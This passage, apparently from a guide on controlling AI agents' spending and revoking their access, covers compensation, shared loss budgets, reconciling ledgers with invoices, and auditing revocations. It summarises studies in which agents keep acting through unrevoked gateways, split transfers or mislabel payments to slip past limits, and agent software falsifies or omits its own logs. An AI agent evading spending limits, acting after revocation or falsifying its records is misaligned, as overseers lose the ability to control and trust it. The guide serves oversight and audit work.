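| Uncertain operation | $300 | All of it, if the operation never took place and never will |
| 300 unused GPU-hours | $900 at cost | Computing time, if another agent needs it |
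| 100 used GPU-hours | $300 | Nothing |
| On-demand machines | $1,500 | Nothing |

The company therefore recovers 25 per cent of the grant immediately, and at most $1,300 in cash. Reassigning all 300 GPU-hours would bring the total to $2,200 in value, or 55 per cent. The other $1,800 is lost, and the $300 for the uncertain operation is also lost if it went through.

The $900 is the least reliable figure because it is what A paid for the hours, while their value is what another agent would otherwise have spent. If B needed 300 GPU-hours and would have paid $3 for each, the company would save $900. If B needed only 120, it would save $360. If B needed all 300 but could have rented the same machines for $2 an hour, it would save $600. B also works at provider 2, so it would need an identity at provider 1 and its data would have to move there.

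Delay reduces the value further. Suppose A's purchase was a block of four GPUs for a fixed period. The 300 remaining GPU-hours would then last 75 hours, and each idle hour would waste $12. If the company took a day to approve the transfer, 96 GPU-hours would expire, leaving 204 that cost $612. The most it could recover would fall from $2,200 to $1,912.

In the ledger, the company should move the hours from A's capacity account to B's and leave the money accounts unchanged. If it also credited $900 to the coordinator's available money, agents could spend $900 that provider 1 still has. The $1,800 may also have bought something useful, such as a partly trained model, which is another reason to check the disks before deleting them.

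### A refund is a new action

Most real attempts at reversal use compensation, which means taking a further action to offset an earlier one. The idea has a long history in databases. In *Sagas* (1987), Garcia-Molina and Salem considered jobs too long to run as a single transaction, which a database could simply have cancelled as a whole. They divided such a job into steps $T_1$ to $T_n$ and gave each step that might need undoing a compensating action $C_i$. The system then aims for one of two outcomes:

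$$T_1, T_2, \ldots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \ldots, T_j, C_j, \ldots, C_1$$

Either every step finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. Compensation doesn't restore the exact earlier state, because other users may have seen or used the intermediate results. For example, cancelling a hotel booking frees the room, but another guest may already have gone elsewhere because the hotel was full.

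Suppose agent A copied customer records to a rented machine and then emailed a partner a link to them. To compensate, the company would disable the link and tell the partner to ignore the email, then delete the copy. All of these steps could succeed and the partner might still have the records, if it downloaded them before the company disabled the link.

A compensating action can also fail. Returning an AWS Savings Plan, for example, requires its own permission, and AWS refuses the request if payment for the plan is still pending, the return window has closed, or the company has reached its return limit. Upfront purchases by customers registered with AWS in Brazil or Turkey can't be returned. Nobody can reverse a return, even if it was for the wrong plan.

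A successful return can cost money too. AWS refunds the upfront charge, but it charges on-demand rates for any use the plan had covered, unless another plan applies. If the plan's prices were 30 per cent below on-demand rates, A would now pay $1,000 for machines that had cost $700.

The company should therefore put each compensation through the ledger like any other operation, and make sure someone still has the credentials to carry it out. If a compensation gets no response, the company shouldn't simply retry it, because a repeated cancellation could end a second, legitimate order.

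### Limit commitments before agents make them

Since refunds are unreliable, the company has more control before a purchase than after it. The simplest control is to separate permission to use resources from permission to commit to them. A could start and stop machines by the hour, while only a person or a purchasing program could buy anything nonrefundable. Google Cloud already does this to some extent for spend-based commitments, which it says only a Billing Account Administrator can buy. For resource-based commitments, it lets customers cap how much hardware they can commit to, so the company could set a low cap that A can't change. Merging, extending and renewing commitments need the same restriction as buying them.

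Shorter terms help because plans for agents change quickly. Google Cloud calculates that a commitment with a 30 per cent discount pays off only if the customer uses the machine more than 70 per cent of the time. For a one-year commitment, that is about eight and a half months of continuous use. If the customer might end the agent's job before then and has no other use for the machine, on-demand pricing may be cheaper.

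Approval should depend on how much money the company couldn't recover, which may be far more than the first payment. Suppose agent A has $1,000 free and requests a one-year commitment at $1 an hour. The first month costs about $730, so a check on the current balance would allow it. The ledger should instead reserve the full $8,760, which would make the request fail. By contrast, A could rent $730 worth of on-demand machines without much risk, because the company can stop them after an hour.

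A sensible rule might let A spend up to $500 an hour on machines it can release, but require a person's approval for any nonrefundable purchase above $100. The gateway has to enforce this rule. *Bounded Agents* requires an approval token for high-impact actions and enforces this outside the language model, because a model can ignore an instruction to ask first. The paper also sets separate limits on compute cost and irreversible effects.

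### A shared limit on losses

Even when each agent stays within its own limit, many small purchases can add up to a loss nobody approved. *The Irreversibility Budget*, by Bardia Mohammadi and Laurent Bindschaedler of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems, proposes keeping a single running total of possible losses across all of an organisation's agents.

The system gives each action a charge. This isn't its price but the loss that would remain after every available refund or other recovery. Since nobody knows that loss in advance, the system uses a cautious estimate, such as an amount that the actual loss would exceed in only 5 per cent of cases. It allows an action with charge $c$ only if

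$$\text{reserved} + \text{already charged} + c \leq B$$

where $B$ is the limit. The inequality must hold for the agent, for the workflow it belongs to, and for the whole organisation. If a person approves an exception, the system records the extra risk separately and leaves $B$ unchanged.

A trusted registry sets the charge based on the type of action, which it identifies from the tool and the request. An agent therefore can't lower the charge by labeling a final payment refundable. If the registry can't identify the action, it applies the highest charge that might fit.

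In a simple version, the company could let its agents hold at most $2,000 in nonrefundable purchases between them. A's $1,200 purchase of GPU-hours would leave $800, so the gateway would refuse a $900 block for B, even though B has $2,200 to spend.

Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested the idea in a simulation of 50 purchasing agents. Each could place orders of up to $50,000, and the organisation could tolerate $250,000 in losses. The agents normally bought at different times, until a supplier's price alert made each one 100 times more likely to buy at any moment. The organisation could recover 75 per cent of an order's value on average, but the system counted 52 per cent of the value against the $250,000 limit to allow for bad outcomes. A typical $15,000 order therefore used $7,800 of the limit, and about 32 such orders would exhaust it.

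With only individual limits, every order passed its check, yet losses exceeded the organisation's tolerance in all 300 runs. They averaged 2.4 times the tolerance with 50 agents and reached 48 times with 1,000. With the shared limit, losses averaged about half the tolerance and never exceeded it. Losses with ten agents stayed within the tolerance even without a shared limit, so a small company may not need one.

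Agents working together also couldn't get around the shared limit by splitting a $1.5 million transfer into small payments. Individual checks allowed the full amount, but the shared limit allowed only $459,000, however finely the agents divided the transfer.

An emergency stop based on actual losses did worse. With instant information, losses exceeded the tolerance by 3 per cent, because the system reacted only after the harmful orders had gone through. When the information arrived 50 steps late in a 1,000-step simulation, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. A company that relies on delayed billing data would face the same problem.

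### What the limit costs in delayed work

The shared limit let through all the routine orders placed before the price alert, but only 14 per cent of the orders that the alert triggered. Some of the refused orders may have been sensible, since it can make sense to buy before a price rise. Once the agents had used up the limit, later routine orders also had to wait for the next period.

Raising the limit reduces the delay but weakens the protection. When Mohammadi and Bindschaedler set it at twice the organisation's tolerance, losses exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs. Other adjustments worked better. Giving each workflow its own limit allowed one that shared the budget with a misbehaving workflow to complete 89 per cent of its work instead of 48 per cent. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93 per cent of the activity after the alert but added $75,000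 in recorded risk. A company would need enough staff to review those requests properly.

The protection depends heavily on correct charges. When the system charged half the proper amount, losses exceeded the tolerance in 32 per cent of runs. When agents managed to pass off final payments as refundable, that rose to 77 per cent. When the system charged four times too much, the agents completed only 5 per cent of their purchases by value. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler recommend charging too much when in doubt, because overcharging is easier to notice: people complain when their orders fail.

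All these figures come from a simulation with invented orders and known probabilities of recovery. The simulation did not include refunds, which could free some of the limit and shorten real delays. Real charges would be harder to estimate.

The hardest problem is that recoveries can fail together. In one test, the price alert also cut the average recovery from 75 to 25 per cent. The system kept its charges the same, and losses exceeded the tolerance in 59 per cent of runs. Raising the charges helped only if the system detected the drop almost at once. After a delay of five steps, losses still exceeded the tolerance in 39 per cent of runs, and after ten steps raising them made no difference.

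A's GPU-hours could lose their value in the same way. They are worth up to $900 as long as another agent needs them, but if a security alert made the company stop all its agents at once, every agent's prepaid hours would go unused because no agent would be running.

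## Audit the record and prove that revocation worked

The company has returned A's free $1,000 to the coordinator and withdrawn everything it could find at both providers. An auditor still has to check both whether the ledger matches what the agents hold and whether the revocation took effect, because either can be true without the other. For example, the ledger may correctly show D's grant as ended while one of provider 2's servers still accepts D's token. Or both providers may refuse every request from A and D while the ledger omits a disk that A left behind.

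"We revoked A" is too vague to audit. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that an auditor can check a claim about an agent only if someone first specifies the policy, the actions and period covered, the records needed to settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. A checkable version might be: "From 12:05 on 7 October to midnight on 14 October, providers 1 and 2 carried out no action that relied on A's authority." The auditor would test this against both providers' logs and the company's own databases.

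A single forbidden action disproves the claim, even if many other records are missing. To support the claim, the auditor needs evidence that the records include every relevant action. If the auditor lacks that evidence, Zhao calls the claim undecidable and asks the auditor to name the missing record.

### Compare the records in both directions

The auditor checks the ledger against the providers' permission inventories, activity logs and invoices. Looking up each ledger entry at the provider tests whether the entry is true, but can't reveal a disk that nobody recorded. The auditor therefore also looks up each provider record in the ledger to test whether the ledger is complete.

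| Mismatch | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger shows a permission as ended, but the inventory lists it | The withdrawal failed or hasn't spread yet, or the listing is inactive | Whether a test call works |
| The inventory lists a permission that isn't in the ledger | The agent acquired it, or an administrator granted it directly | The log entry for its creation |
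| The log shows an action that isn't in the ledger | The agent bypassed the gateway, or another program used its identity | Which credential made the request |
| The ledger shows an action that isn't in the log | The request never arrived, the log is late, or the entry is false | The system that the action should have changed |
| The invoice shows a charge that isn't in the ledger | Nobody recorded the resource, or its label is wrong | Who created the resource, and when |
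| The ledger shows a charge that isn't on the invoice | The bill is late or wrong, or the operation never ran | The final invoice for that period |
| The amounts differ | The price changed, or the two records cover different dates | The price list and the dates of use |

The auditor should compare individual lines as well as totals. The totals would still agree if provider 1 left out a $60 charge for a machine but billed $60 for an unrecorded disk.

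*The Two-Ledger Model* (Acharya, 2026) divides the difference between a company's records and its bill into four parts: price differences, use close to the end of a billing period, unused shared capacity, and use that nobody recorded. In an invented example, the difference is 7.4 per cent of one provider's bill. The first three parts account for 3.4 percentage points, and the other 4 come from a team that has been paying for a language model with a company card.

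Acharya also tested the method on a simulated month of bills with known errors. It estimated unrecorded spending to within 0.24 percentage points of the bill and calculated a 3 per cent overcharge to the cent. A real invoice could be much harder to explain, because Acharya generated this data and chose the errors.

When the auditor can't tell which agent caused a charge, it is better to leave the charge unassigned than to guess. In another of Acharya's simulations, a program assigned costs to business transactions when many records lacked an identifier. When it accepted matches with 80 per cent confidence, it misassigned 7.6 per cent of spending. At 95 per cent confidence, it made no mistakes but left 15.6 per cent unassigned.

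The shared billing format FOCUS is becoming more useful for this work. According to Acharya, version 1.4, from June 2026, added ways to match charges to invoices and mark a billing period as final. Version 1.5, planned for December, is meant to identify the person or agent behind a charge.

### A $60 disk that nobody recorded

Suppose the company revoked A's grant on 7 October, and provider 1's invoice for October includes $60 for a disk that isn't in the ledger. The invoice arrived after the revocation, but A may have created the disk long before, since providers keep charging for a disk after its machine stops.

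The $60 charge is a first clue to the disk's age. At ten cents per gigabyte a month, a 600-gigabyte disk costs $60 for a full month. If the disk is that size, it has probably existed since at least 1 October. If someone created it on 8 October and provider 1 charges by the day, the $60 would cover 24 of the month's 31 days, and the disk would be about 775 gigabytes.

The auditor then looks for the disk's creation in the activity log.

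- **A created it before the revocation.** The ledger was incomplete and the company hadn't released everything A held, but the revocation itself may have worked.
- **A, or a job that A left behind, created it after the revocation.** Some of A's authority survived, and the auditor has to find out which credential or job still carries it.
- **Someone else created it.** The label is wrong, and the charge belongs to another grant.
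- **The log doesn't go back far enough.** The auditor can't determine who created it unless another record does.

Suppose A created the disk in September. The company adds it to the ledger under A's grant. Because A's available money has already gone back to the coordinator, the $60 comes from the coordinator's account. The agents' available money falls from $6,200 to $6,140, and committed money rises from $3,500 to $3,560. With the $300 still in quarantine, the total remains $10,000.

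The company then copies anything it needs from the disk, deletes the disk, and checks that the inventory no longer lists it. If it does this at the end of 10 November, it will owe another $20 for November and should reserve the money now. The auditor should also find out why the ledger missed the disk. If the gateway recorded A's machines but not the disks that came with them, there may be other unrecorded disks.

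### Six stages from decision to effect

For the second audit question, *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. In the system it considers, an issuer sends a notice to one or more receivers, and each receiver passes it on to the gateways that control an agent's tools.

| Stage | What has happened | What may still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
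| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation | No other system has the news yet |
| C1 | The sender has queued a signed notice | The notice may never leave the queue |
| C2 | The receiver has acknowledged the notice | The receiver may not have saved it |
| C3 | The receiver has verified and saved the notice | The gateways may not have received it |
| C4 | Every gateway has installed the block and issued a receipt | A call may still get past a gateway |
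| C5 | No forbidden action has taken effect during a set period | Something may happen later, or somewhere nobody is watching |

For a delegation $e$ and an observation period $W$, the revocation is complete if

$$C0(e) \;\wedge\; \bigwedge_{g \in G(e)} \big( C4(g,e) \wedge C5(g,e,W) \big)$$

where $G(e)$ is the set of gateways that might accept the delegation. In words, the issuer must have recorded the revocation, every one of those gateways must have installed the block, and no forbidden action may have taken effect through any of them. The formula leaves out C1 to C3 because they show only how far the notice has travelled. Two revocations can look identical up to C3 even though every gateway enforces one of them and a gateway ignores the other.

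C5 requires someone to check the file store or database that an action would have changed. A gateway's report that it refused a call isn't enough.

If the observation period starts when the last gateway installs the block, the auditor will miss whatever the agent did between the decision to revoke access and that moment. The report should therefore give both times and list any actions the agent took in between.

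### One broken path and 112 unwanted actions

Liu and colleagues tested how far receipt and enforcement can diverge. They rented 16 AWS machines. Eight ran gateways in three zones, and the others ran a Keycloak identity server, two receivers, the storage systems and the test equipment. Each receiver was responsible for four gateways.

In each round, Keycloak ended a session and sent a signed notice to both receivers. The team then attempted 225 calls with the old authority. Each call would have written a file or a database row, so the team could count the effects directly.

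With normal delivery, none of the calls took effect. The team then used a firewall rule to cut the path between the second receiver and its four gateways. That receiver still acknowledged and saved the notice, so everything looked normal up to C3. But its gateways allowed all 112 calls assigned to them, and every call took effect. After the team restored the path, no calls took effect.

The team ran 30 blocks, each with normal delivery, a broken path and a recovery. It then set up a second deployment and ran another 30. The result was the same in all 60 blocks, with 3,360 unwanted changes in each deployment.

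The experiment shows that a receiver can confirm a revocation while agents continue to act through the gateways behind it. The counts are identical because the team assigned calls to gateways in rotation. Each of the four disconnected gateways always received 28 calls, which makes 112, so the 60 blocks aren't independent samples. Nor does 112 out of 225 estimate how often revocations fail in practice, because the share depends on how many gateways the team disconnected. If the team had disconnected only one of the four, 28 calls would have taken effect, or about 12 per cent.

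A second delivery route wouldn't necessarily fix this. Liu and colleagues also successfully had a receiver request notices from Keycloak. But once a receiver has acknowledged a notice that Keycloak sent, Keycloak no longer treats it as pending, so a later request wouldn't return it. A repair has to start from the missing gateway receipt.

### A live agent after revocation

The calls in that experiment came from a fixed list. Liu and colleagues also tested an existing agent, taken from the MCPMark set of tool-use tasks, that chose each step after seeing the previous result. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an older and smaller model, and attempted ten tasks twice under each condition. In the two conditions below, Keycloak ended the agent's session after its first call.

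| | Normal delivery | Path broken after receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent made later calls | 17 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Later changes to files or databases | 0 | 145 |

The difference between 31 and 344 calls doesn't measure a failure rate, because an agent whose calls succeed has more reason to continue. The agent completed its task in only 4 of the 60 runs, 20 of which had no revocation. The test shows that a live agent can keep changing things after a revocation, but it doesn't show how much damage a more capable agent would do.

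In three runs with normal delivery, the agent made no further calls. The team classed these runs as "no exposure" rather than successful revocations, because nothing had tested the block. Similarly, a week without activity from A may mean that provider 1 blocks A's credentials, or only that nobody has used them.

Liu and colleagues built a monitor that combines gateway receipts with observed effects. It gives one of four verdicts: complete within stated limits, partly enforced, undetermined, or violated. A late receipt can't reverse a verdict of violated.

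The team compared the monitor with two simpler rules on eight constructed cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. The rule that treated C3 as completion wrongly approved all seven incomplete cases, and the rule that treated C4 as completion wrongly approved five. The monitor wrongly approved none. Its perfect score is unsurprising because the same team defined completion and chose the cases, but the simpler rules' errors show what an auditor would miss by stopping at C3 or C4.

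### Try the revoked credential

A lack of logged activity after a revocation is weak evidence that it worked, so the auditor should also make test calls. These should use the revoked credential itself, because a new one for the same role may behave differently. Each call should be harmless and known to have worked before the revocation.

A single refused request doesn't prove that a key has been revoked. Leon (2026), in *Google API keys keep working after you delete them*, describes ten trials in which the security firm Aikido deleted a key and then sent three to five requests a second. The last successful request came between about 8 and 23 minutes after the deletion, with a median of around 16 minutes. Google had told users on the deletion screen that the key could no longer make requests.

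The failures were also uneven. One minute after deletion, 79 per cent of requests succeeded in one trial and only 5 per cent in another. At 5 per cent, a single test call would have a 95 per cent chance of being refused. If the results were independent, the chance that ten calls in a row would all fail is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

So an auditor could see ten refusals from a key that still works. The success rate also varied by location. In a second set of trials, the median was 22 per cent from a machine in Southeast Asia and about 49 per cent from machines in the United States and Europe.

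The auditor should therefore repeat the call from several places until the longest known delay has passed. Leon recommends allowing 30 minutes for these keys. Other Google credentials stopped working sooner, after about a minute for a newer type of Gemini key and five seconds for service account keys. Google first declined to change the delay but reopened the report as an urgent bug on 22 May 2026, so the delay may have changed since.

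Some systems make the delay after a revocation easier to predict. The prototype in *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) checks for revocations every five seconds. In its developers' test, it started refusing all requests within 5.2 seconds.

The test also needs a call that should succeed. Otherwise, the auditor might mistake an outage for a successful revocation. *Optional Traps* (2026) reports a test in which a login to a decoy service triggered the revocation of an attacker's access. The gateway refused the attacker's token within 303 milliseconds of the login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The preprint includes the caveat that these are single observations. In the company's case, D's credential should fail at provider 2, while C's should still work for B. C's success would also show that the company hasn't removed too much.

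Even a thorough test of a revoked credential doesn't show whether work the provider has already accepted can still run. *Nexus* describes six runs on an Android device in which the device's token was replaced while a command was waiting. The server rejected the old token every time, and no command finished during the roughly ten-second observation period. But the commands stayed in the queue, which testing only the old token would not have revealed, and they could still run once someone reconnected the device with a new token.

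### What receipts and logs prove

A signed receipt is a statement with a digital signature, which shows whose key signed it and whether anyone has altered it since. Its value as evidence depends on who holds the key. *Notarized Agents* (2026) has the service that receives an agent's request sign the receipt, and contrasts this with an existing specification called Agent Receipts, in which the agent's platform signs. If the company runs that platform, a receipt signed by the platform is only the company's own claim, with no independent confirmation.

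A gateway's receipt can show that the gateway reported installing a block for A, but not that every request goes through that gateway. A missing receipt is also hard to interpret, since the action may never have happened or somebody may have withheld the receipt. Liu and colleagues point out that *Notarized Agents* acknowledges this limitation.

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Many such logs use a hash chain, in which each entry includes a short fingerprint of the entry before it. If someone edits an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so an outside party should keep a copy of the latest fingerprint.

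None of this reveals an action that the log never recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a log of this kind, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth, or a person may have used the account, so the auditor needs another record to determine which.

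| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Refused test calls | The provider refused this credential at these times and places | That other credentials and queued jobs are harmless |
| A signed receipt | The holder of a particular key made this statement | That the statement is true or that no receipt is missing |
| An append-only log | Nobody has changed the recorded entries | That the log includes every action |
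| The contents of the target system | Whether a particular change took place | Which authority caused it, unless the system records that |

### Keep the agent away from its own audit trail

If A or the software that runs it wrote the only record of A's actions, either could hide a purchase by not recording it. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) made such software falsify its records in 28 runs. In half of the runs it left out a reply from the language model, and in the other half it invented a sentence. The software also protected each record with a hash chain, and all 28 chains passed verification because the records were false from the start.

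Records can also be incomplete by accident. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, omitted some of the model's tool calls from its records in 19 of 28 unmodified runs. For instance, when the model sent several calls at once, the software rejected the reply and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework.

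Careful reading still misses many altered records. In a test that included 115 records with one altered item each, two of three language models detected about half of the alterations. The third detected 85 per cent but also flagged 42 per cent of the unaltered records. Panels of three people detected 37 per cent of the alterations.

Comparing the record with a separate log of the messages to and from the model, which the team kept outside the agent's software, worked much better. A program that compared the two found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. The team had finalized the program's rules before those runs, but the team had also made the alterations itself.

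Zhan and colleagues put a similar log in Airlock, outside the part of the system where the agent runs. It records every network connection that leaves the machine, whatever the agent reports, and sends its entries to a protected remote log, so the evidence survives if someone later breaks into the machine. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents instead keep a simple log file that a malicious tool can overwrite.

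The company should store copies of provider 1's logs in an account that A can't reach. It should also stop the administrators who carry out revocations from editing those copies, so that they can't hide their own mistakes. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) points to NIST controls for separating such duties and protecting audit records. When several organisations are involved, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever coordinates the agents, here the company, responsible for keeping the organisations' records consistent.

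### How long to keep the evidence

Auditors want detailed logs that go back a long way, but such logs can be a privacy risk. If A read customer records and the log kept everything A read, the company would have a second copy of those records to protect. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn that detailed logs can also expose employees' work and credentials to developers or auditors who don't need to see either.

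Most questions about a revocation don't require that content. The auditor needs to know which credential made a request, when, to which system, and with what result. Zhao recommends keeping only the fields the verdict depends on, with limits on access and retention. But to find out which customers' data A disclosed, the company needs at least the identifiers of the records A read.

*Agent Flight Recorder* encrypts the contents of its entries and lets the owner disclose one event at a time. A company can go further and store only a fingerprint of the contents in the hash chain. It can then keep the contents elsewhere and delete them when they are no longer needed, without breaking the chain. The fingerprint should include a secret random value, because otherwise somebody could recover a phone number by calculating the fingerprint of every possible number.

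The company should keep the basic records of A's grant at least until every credential derived from it has expired, provider 1's bill is final, and someone has resolved the $300 in quarantine. It can usually delete the contents of A's requests sooner.

### What public documents reveal about recovery

A company choosing an agent system might consult public documents to learn how to stop the agent and repair any damage. Shi and DiFranzo searched 63 such sources for clear descriptions of several functions. The sources were 46 research papers and 17 other items, including technical documentation and governance frameworks.

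| Function | Sources with a clear description, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| How the agent uses tools | 40 |
| Monitoring or records of its actions | 37 |
| A check before an important action | 6 |
| Independent checking of results | 4 |
| Recovery or rollback | 2 |
| A way for people to challenge an action | 1 |

The only two clear descriptions of recovery were in research papers. Another 38 sources described it partially, for example by mentioning snapshots without explaining which effects they could undo. Retrying a failed task didn't count as recovery.

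Shi and DiFranzo caution that these counts don't show how common such functions are. They chose sources with plenty of technical detail, one person did most of the classification, and no one completed an independent check of it. Some systems may also have controls that their developers haven't published. Still, the review suggests that a buyer who wants to know about recovery will usually have to ask the vendor and test the answer.

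### A checklist for the auditor

The checklist uses the same order of priority as Zhu and Wang's three verdicts. A revocation is incomplete if any check finds that the old authority still works. If none does, but any check lacks the necessary records, the revocation is unproven. It is complete only if it passes every check, and only for the systems and period the auditor named.

If A created the $60 disk in September, the disk wouldn't make A's revocation incomplete, but the company would still have to delete it. Until provider 1's October bill is final, the best possible verdict is "unproven".

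| Check | Complete | Incomplete | Unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | The list covers every credential, gateway and job under the grant | A search finds a working credential that isn't on the list | Nobody can show that the list is complete |
| Enforcement | Every gateway has issued a receipt for the block | A gateway still accepts the old authority | A receipt is missing |
| Test calls | The old credential fails from every location after the longest expected delay, and a valid one works | The old credential still works after that delay | The valid credential fails too, or the test was too short |
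| Effects | Independent records show no forbidden action during the period | A forbidden action took effect | The only record comes from the agent or its software |
| Pending work | Every job and message has a final outcome | A job can still act under the old authority | A provider can't list its pending jobs |
| Charges | The bill is final, and every charge has an explanation | A charge leads to new use of the old authority | The bill isn't final, or a charge has no explanation |
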